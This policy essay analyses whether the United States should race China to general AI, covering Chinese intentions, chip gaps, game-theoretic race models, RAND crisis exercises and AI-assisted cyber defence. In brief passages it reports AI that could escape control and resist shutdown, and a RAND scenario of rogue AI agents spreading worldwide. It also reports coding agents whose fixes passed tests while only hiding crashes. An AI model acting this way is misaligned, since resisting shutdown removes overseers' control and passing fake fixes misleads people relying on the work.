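Official publications have also begun to discuss losing control of AI. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The blogger adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slower development. Two months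 earlier the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. But Beijing rejected American calls to slow down, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue AI.

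These warnings suggest that Chinese leaders see the danger of racing, but they don't show that Beijing will hold back. Anyone who thinks AI could escape human control must also think it could become extremely powerful, and Amodei has long treated that potential power as a reason for his own side to stay ahead. Trump said on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's official record of the meeting adds little detail.

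### The companies' goals

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build general AI. Thompson reports that comments leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to it. Moonshot describes its goals as AGI and globalisation. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" in a speech that sent the company's shares to historic levels, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. More recently, jacquesthibs reports, Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Executives have an incentive to say such things to impress investors, but American executives have the same incentive, and the leading American companies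 clearly mean it.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who considers himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take general AI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He also said they see themselves as fast followers who expect American companies to do the hard work of making models safe and secure, and who plan to build on the results. A fast follower could still put dangerous models into many people's hands, but it won't reach general AI first unless the leader slows down or stumbles.

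Chinese researchers may also have a different route in mind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect general AI to emerge slowly from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, while Americans more often expect software alone to produce it suddenly. Qian suggests that each side imagines the route that suits its strengths, which are factories in China and chips in the United States. If the Chinese researchers are right, Beijing's spending on robots also funds work toward general AI, even if officials don't call it that.

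### A different race or a delayed one

In the January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the United States and China are not running the same race. He described a contest in many areas, including the best models, computing power, worldwide influence over technology and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He thought each country might lead in some of these areas, with neither leading in all of them. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing to build general AI while China pursues long-term development.

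David Edelman, a former White House official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that Americans often use the AI race to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China it is a real political and economic imperative. But he thinks the Chinese are mainly racing to apply AI.

Anthropic believes the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) likewise says the party sees AI as central to its competition with the United States. If they are right, Beijing may want general AI but be waiting for more chips before trying to build it, or be trying in secret.

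Beijing's current policies don't show whether it wants general AI, because a government short of chips would encourage efficient models, robots and wide adoption either way. Chan attributes China's approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Chan also compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, but that effort could be meant to protect Chinese industries from American sanctions or to prepare for a later attempt at general AI. How Beijing uses its chips as the supply grows will be better evidence. A later race for general AI would look much more likely if Beijing gave a large share to one company for a single training effort than if it spread them among manufacturers and hospitals.

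Beijing could hide its intentions more easily than it could hide a huge data centre. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates the capacity of Chinese sites from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. This evidence doesn't show what the chips are computing. But China has so few advanced chips that it could hardly build a site as large as America's largest without taking chips from other users.

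### What China can build with its chips

Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that first shipped in 2022. It is one of the largest data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Kahl wrote that American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%.

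The gap in new chips is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. That gives Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's output in computing power, and its chips for the year would fill only about three quarters of Colossus 2. These figures only approximate the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells its chips around the world and both countries have other chip designers. China's Cambricon, for example, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, and Google and Amazon design their own.

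Huawei's biggest problem is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running, and Chinese manufacturers make very little of it. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects the shortage to ease as Chinese production grows, but thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

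China could still build a very capable model. A single training run uses only part of a country's chips, and a government can pool them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham assesses this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But the chip shortage will matter more if progress comes to depend on recursive self-improvement, which takes chips both to run automated researchers and to test their ideas.

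### Export controls, chip sales, smuggling and copying

The United States stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei during Trump's first term, and has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. China also can't buy the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Its factories must use older machines that need more printing steps, which ruins more chips and makes each one more expensive.

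Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run, but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run by forcing the country to build its own supply chain. Nvidia had 90% or more of the Chinese market before 2023, but Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it in 2025. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and sees little sign that those programmes will threaten the American lead. Both could be right, because Chinese chipmakers can win customers at home while Nvidia is shut out and still make too few chips for China to catch up.

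In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so by Epoch's measure three million would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Kahl explains that the administration expected the sales to earn money for American companies and spread American technical standards without endangering the lead. He feared that China would use the chips to spread its own cheaper technology worldwide. The effect on the gap depends on how many chips Nvidia delivers, which Washington can limit.

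Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese companies also obtain smuggled American chips and use computing power in other countries, which doesn't require bringing chips into China.

Distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, brings Chinese models closer to the frontier without giving China more chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described large distillation campaigns run through networks of accounts that hide who is behind them. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't explain all of China's progress, since Chinese labs have also published original methods for getting more out of limited computing power. Distillation is also a poor way to reach general AI first, because it depends on someone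 else having already built a better model.

### How many months China is behind

Using a single index of overall capability, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Several other estimates are lower. A September 2026 Mozilla report put the gap at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI similarly estimates that the best open-weight models from any country have lagged the best closed ones by four months since January. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as export controls tightened.

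Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the gap. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. Analysts can compare it with the American model that scores just below it, with the one just above it, or with a smooth curve, the method scaling01 prefers in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 148 in January and one that scores 155 in April, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 150 in August. The Chinese company is seven months behind by the first method and four by the second.

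The choice of test can matter even more. In July 2026 Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in a joint American and British government study, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for general ability, but China may be much further behind in some skills that matter for security. These estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. As AI development speeds up, each month of lag means a larger difference in capability.

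### What the gap means for the case for haste

If the United States leads by two months, almost any delay could put China ahead, which strengthens the case for haste. If it leads by 14 months, it has less reason to hurry and can use some of that time to work on safety. In 2026 Trump said that America was "leading China by a lot", and Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". If they were right, they had less reason to oppose rules that would delay American companies by a few weeks.

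Slowing down also shrinks the American lead less if Chinese companies rely on American progress. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops for six. If half of China's progress comes from copying American models, China advances only three months' worth in that time, and the lead is still four months rather than one. The United States also gains less by speeding up, because a country that copies it will speed up too. Washington could instead widen the gap by restricting chip sales to China, which doesn't require American companies to build general AI sooner.

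American racing could also change what China wants. By Chan's account, the chip controls already led Chinese policymakers to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. A Chinese leader who read that, and then saw the American government announce a "race for Super Intelligence" on its website, might decide that using AI in factories was not enough. Supporters of racing can answer that in 2017, well before Washington began to talk about a race to general AI, Beijing adopted the goal of leading the world in AI. But the 2017 plan was mainly about using AI throughout the economy, and an American crash programme to build general AI would give Beijing a strong reason to start one too.

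## Studies of what a lead in general AI would be worth

A lead of several months in general AI is worth racing for only if a country can turn it into power before its rival catches up. Researchers at RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and several universities have tried to work out how that might happen. Some trace the steps from a new model to a stronger economy or army. Others model the race as a two-player game, and others ask experts to advise a president through an imaginary crisis.

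### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on five hard problems that general AI would create for national security. Mitre (2025) presented them to a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

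The first problem is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computers that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with its own. The case for racing depends heavily on weapons of this kind, because the second country to get one might never have the chance to use it. But a country that can no longer retaliate through computer networks may still have aircraft, submarines and nuclear missiles.

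The second problem is a systemic shift, in which AI changes what wins wars. It might favour forces that hide or forces that search for them, a few precise weapons or a mass of cheap ones, and central or dispersed command. A country doesn't have to be first to deal with this problem. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation to support the view that adopting a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough. If AI makes swarms of cheap drones more useful than large warships, for example, a country that builds general AI first but keeps its old fleet could lose to one that gets it a year later and has the drone factories.

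A lead gives much less protection against the other three problems. General AI could coach people with no expertise through making dangerous weapons. It could act on its own, beyond anyone's control, and resist being shut down. The race itself could start a war if one government overestimated what its rival was about to achieve. NSI (2025), a summary of Mitre's remarks under the same title, also reports his warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. A crash programme to get a wonder weapon first, for example, could alarm the rival and make war more likely.

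Mitre wanted the government to understand the latest models, let military operators experiment with them to look for possible wonder weapons, and make plans for emergencies, including one in which China gets ahead. The government could do all of this with models that companies already have.

### From a capable model to national power

Jacob Stokes examined the path from technology to power in more detail in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August. He assumes that general AI, which he defines as AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks, already exists or is about to. He then proposes five mechanisms through which it could change the balance between the United States and China:

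1. It increases economic growth and the capacity to produce goods.
2. It gives one country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
3. It creates new military capabilities.
4. It escapes control or pursues the wrong goals on a large scale.
5. It has political effects further down the line.

The first three mechanisms could benefit the leader, but none of them works by itself. Stokes found that building general AI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks and do them at a lower cost than the alternatives. He expects this to be unworkable in some cases. For instance, a model might design an excellent submarine, but a navy couldn't start building it if its shipyards were full for the next ten years.

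Losing control of general AI could harm the leading country as much as any other, and so could the political effects. Stokes recommends programmes to soften general AI's impact on society so that the country stays stable at home. A country that gained a richer economy and a better army could still fall behind its rivals if mass unemployment made it ungovernable.

Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing general AI, one is close to having it, one has it, and both have it. A lead is worth whatever its holder can do during the third phase, so its value depends heavily on how long that phase lasts. But the phases may blur together if general AI arrives gradually or nobody can see it arrive. In that case, the leader might not know it had an advantage to use, and its rival might panic too early.

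Two of Stokes's recommendations reflect uncertainty about whether a country could recover from coming second. He wants the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal general AI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if recovery is possible. He also wants an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing it, which would be hard to justify unless coming second might be disastrous. Stokes calls his method "informed speculation", and the report is more useful as a list of what a lead would have to accomplish than as a forecast of whether it would.

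Accidents can reduce what a country gains from AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the race to build general AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries put it to use. The marathon favours countries that handle accidents well. Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from general AI but loses 4 to accidents, while a more careful rival starts a year later, also gains 10 and loses only 2. The rival catches up four years after the leader started and is ahead from then on. This assumes that the leader cannot use its first year to cripple the rival, or to improve its AI so much that the rival never reaches the same yearly gain.

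### Disagreement about power and speed

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how much a lead in general AI would be worth and whether it is wise to hurry. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection. The political scientist James Fearon thinks general AI will leave nuclear powers vulnerable to one another, so even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a rival that still had nuclear weapons. If he is right, a lead might make a country much richer and stronger without letting it impose its will on China. Fearon worries more that general AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

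Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout strategy, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to be able to disarm it has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Even if Fearon's argument is correct, it might therefore not prevent a war unless leaders on both sides believed it.

Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly because she thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before general AI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do. Shortening that period would leave fewer chances to miscalculate. She also argues that general AI could help governments simulate a crisis and see how an adversary would read a blockade or sanctions. However, Kreps assumes that governments can observe one another's progress through published tests and the size of training runs, and she wants countries to treat general AI as shared infrastructure.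 A secret national project to get ahead would prolong the uncertainty she considers dangerous.

Miles Brundage, a contributor, expects speed itself to cause disasters and theft to keep any lead short. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps put full general AI 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable, which leaves less time for the shared tests and protocols that Kreps wants.

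### Early models of the race

Economic models of cutting corners on AI safety go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

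If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams face a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, because winning is no longer worth the extra danger.

In this model, more information about capabilities increases the risk. Two fully hostile teams face a risk of 67% if they know their own capabilities and 50% if they don't. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and when teams can see one another's capabilities, a close race gives the leader a reason to take them too. The model treats safety only as something that slows a team down, and each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint.

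Some behaviour by the companies fits the central assumption. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change.

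*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), applies similar reasoning to two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first country to build general AI gets a value of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss c from the shared danger. If they choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x.

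The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first rather than second. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of the difference between A and B, or 2. If c is below 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. If c is above 2, neither wants to be the first to break an agreement to go slowly, so the agreement is stable.

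Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates the whole danger. If the other country goes slowly, it doesn't make things safer and only lowers its own chance of winning. They list this assumption among those that future work could change. The model is also symmetrical, and it leaves out the possibility that being second is better because a country can copy the winner and learn from its accidents.

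### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how much the case for racing depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets 10 for winning, −10 for losing, 0 if both hold back, and −100 if there is a catastrophe. A country that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability r and otherwise wins. If both race, they cause a catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

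The expected results are:

- A lone racer gets 10(1 − r) − 100r, or 10 − 110r.
- A country that holds back while the other races gets −10(1 − r) − 100r, or −10 − 90r.
- Two racers each get −100d, since their chances of winning and losing cancel out.

If r is 5%, holding back against a racer yields −14.5. Racing is the better reply only if −100d is higher than that, so d must be below 14.5%. Racing alone beats the 0 from mutual restraint only if 10 − 110r is positive, which means that r must be below about 9.1%. The two limits produce four kinds of game:

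| Risk from one racer (r) | Risk from two racers (d) | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Race | Race | Both race |
| 5% | 20% | Race | Hold back | One races and the other holds back |
| 12% | 15% | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| 12% | 30% | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −10 each, though they would each get 0 if both held back. The second is a game of chicken, in which each country wants to convince the other that it will never stop. Mutual restraint is stable only in the last two rows. In the third row, which matches Katzke and Futerman's view of the race, it also requires the countries to trust each other.

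Supporters and critics of racing disagree about three of the numbers. The first is r, the risk from a single country racing alone. Tegmark and others who think nobody knows how to control general AI would put it far above 9.1%, the limit above which even a country with no rival should hold back. Somebody who trusts a careful American project might put it at 2%. Surveys of AI researchers don't resolve this disagreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of similarly grave outcomes. The paper itself uses 15% for the risk from racing to build superintelligence. The 9.1% limit falls between the 5% and 10% survey figures, and the researchers were not estimating the risk from a single country racing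 alone.

The second number is the risk that a second racer adds. Racing against a rival who is already racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 10(1 − r) percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is 9.5 points when r is 5% and 8.5 points when r is 15%. So someone can think a Chinese project very dangerous and still want to race against it. If China would probably cause a catastrophe anyway, an American project may add little to the danger and might win first. A critic who expects two rushed projects to provoke sabotage or war, as Katzke and Futerman do, will put the added risk much higher. If the two racers ran separate 5% risks, the total would be about 9.8%, an increase of about 4.8 points, so racing would still be better. Holding back is better only if the rivalry itself makes both projects more dangerous.

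The third is how bad losing would be. If a Chinese victory meant permanent dictatorship, valued at −50 rather than −10, the limit on d would rise from 14.5% to about 41%. The limit on r would stay at 9.1%, because a country doesn't lose when both hold back. Fear of China is therefore a reason to race only if China is racing, which makes the disputed evidence about Beijing's goals even more important.

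### What would make restraint stable

Roussel and colleagues also find four possible "worlds", using a more elaborate model in which one country may be ahead. If the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause. In between, they may both prefer a pause but need to trust each other. In the fourth world, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A country that holds back while the other races always loses in the worked example, but in this model a leader can slow down and still win, which is roughly what Amodei hopes American companies can do.

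They argue that the fear of losing control is growing and that a moratorium is becoming more likely to serve each country's interests, though they admit there is little room for one at present. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The worked example gives the same result if d equals r. A racer and a country that holds back then face the same danger, so only the chance of winning affects the choice between them. Making leaders more afraid of AI would not stop such a race unless they also believed that their own restraint makes the world safer.

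A real race unfolds over years, and each side can react to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up (race) or slow down (pace) at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that respond just to the current situation. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, and at high risk only pacing can. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even research that nearly keeps up with capabilities doesn't remove the racing equilibrium.

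In the pacing equilibrium, the leader stops a certain distance above the safe level, and the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. A government that wanted to preserve its lead would find that hard to accept. The model covers firms that maximise profit and does not count wider losses to society. Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to the United States and China, but a state that feared conquest would value staying ahead more than a firm that feared losing customers would.

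They also find that pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the earlier paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that suspect their rival may never stop. Both race until disaster strikes if they trust each other too little, but two rational firms with enough trust are very unlikely to race forever. At levels of trust in between, better monitoring can backfire, since a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second.

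Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, because knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a team to take risks. Here information mostly helps, because knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop. An inspection agreement would be most useful if it could confirm that a training run had ended without revealing how good the model was.

Repeated choices can also support restraint, according to Abraham and colleagues. Two countries can agree to go slowly, each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat only works if cheating can be detected, and it works best if slower development brings large benefits in the meantime and general AI is still far off. As general AI gets closer, the countries have fewer rounds of those benefits left to lose, and winning matters more. So an agreement would have been easier to sustain several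 years ago than in late 2026, unless fear of the danger has grown faster than the temptation to win.

Philip Root is less optimistic about repeated play in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from the simple game that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and possible pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others. Even then, the cooperation he describes is aimed at nonproliferation, so two governments could agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and still compete to build better ones.

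### The Day After exercises

RAND has also watched experts make these decisions in its Day After AGI exercises, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the president on an AI crisis. RAND chooses participants for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and they don't have to prepare. They usually play members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They discuss the crisis, receive an update and discuss it again, while notetakers record what they say.

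RAND ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times and published the results in October 2025. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving general AI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers general AI and asks the government for direct support. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

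Their choices depended on what they thought a lead was worth. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures to save time. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Everyone had to judge the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement without being able to check either. A company that wanted government money would have a reason to make such an announcement, and the government would need its own experts to tell whether it was true.

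The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States by an unknown attacker. About a week later in the game, investigators discover that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through computers worldwide. According to RAND, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis for finding infected machines and shutting them down. Most of these measures would be just as useful to a country behind in AI.

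These exercises are weak evidence about what a lead would achieve. The designers decide what the AI can do, so when participants conclude that a rogue AI would be almost impossible to stop, their conclusion partly reflects the designers' assumptions. The players represent American officials, and the real Chinese government might respond in ways that none of them considered. Players may also give bolder advice in two hours of light role-play without real consequences than they would in a real emergency. RAND uses the exercises to explore the problem and says it would need many more runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best.

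These studies are better evidence about how a government might decide to race. Participants were given the same reports but recommended different policies because they disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. A president who received such conflicting advice would have to choose without knowing who was right.

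## Cyber defence

Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them is the defensive benefit that makes the strongest case for general capability. General-purpose models already do parts of this work better than earlier specialised tools. A country that fell behind could also suffer quickly, because its enemy could turn a new model into an attack without needing factories or shipyards. Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon" was an AI that excelled at finding flaws in an enemy's computers. The people who maintain those computers can use the same ability to remove the flaws.

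### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended, such as read private files. To remove one, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real and serious, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and install the fix on every computer that runs the program. An attacker who knows about the flaw can use it on any computer that lacks the fix.

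Automated tools were doing much of the search for software flaws long before language models. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Anyone can then rerun those inputs to confirm the flaw, though a person still has to judge how much harm it could do. Other tools scan code for suspicious patterns without running it, but they raise many false alarms.

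Engineers still wrote nearly all the fixes. In 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines found and repaired flaws without human help, but only in programs made for the event. Phones and browsers have installed fixes automatically for years, but a hospital scanner's software may not have been updated since the scanner was installed.

Fuzzers do badly when a program accepts only input in a complicated format. A random string of characters is almost never a valid PDF, so a PDF reader rejects it before most of the reader's code runs. To test the rest of the code, a tool needs some information about what input is valid.

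### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how much language models could add to cyber defence. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers took real open-source programs, including some used in health care, and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of these by hand so that the models could not remember them from training.

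A system earned the most points for a working fix and fewer for an input that proved a flaw existed, and it lost points for inaccurate answers. The teams found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and fixed 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 fixes for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws. The teams kept using their systems after the contest and had found 83 more flaws in real software by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

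The average fix took 45 minutes, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. But a task could be as small as correctly judging whether a warning was a false alarm, and several teams often solved the same one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. That is roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 or so different flaws they fixed, not counting two years of engineering. This is still cheap for a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one.

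Every team in the challenge combined specialised testing tools with general-purpose models, so it is not a clean test of narrow AI. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of the two by running an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the contest systems found 22 that it had missed. The researchers credit most of that difference to language models, which could read the code and work out what kind of input it needed. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which more often required structured input.

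Specialised tools still accounted for a good part of the result. One team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models only for supporting jobs such as suggesting starting inputs. It scored second-highest for finding flaws, partly because some rivals' systems stopped working midway. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only the basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

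Fixing flaws proved harder to automate than finding them. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave two AI coding agents a proof of each flaw and asked them to repair it. When people read the repairs that had passed every automatic test, they found that between 38% and 46% were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and one left an image library producing the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The agents used a model from early 2025, and newer ones would surely do better, but a bad fix can still pass its tests. The contest did not require any system to deploy a fix on anybody's computers.

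### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

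Anthropic gave the model to a group of defenders first. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

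Anthropic reported in an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Separately, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model found 6,202 apparent flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious flaws, which is still a large number for one model to find in a few months.

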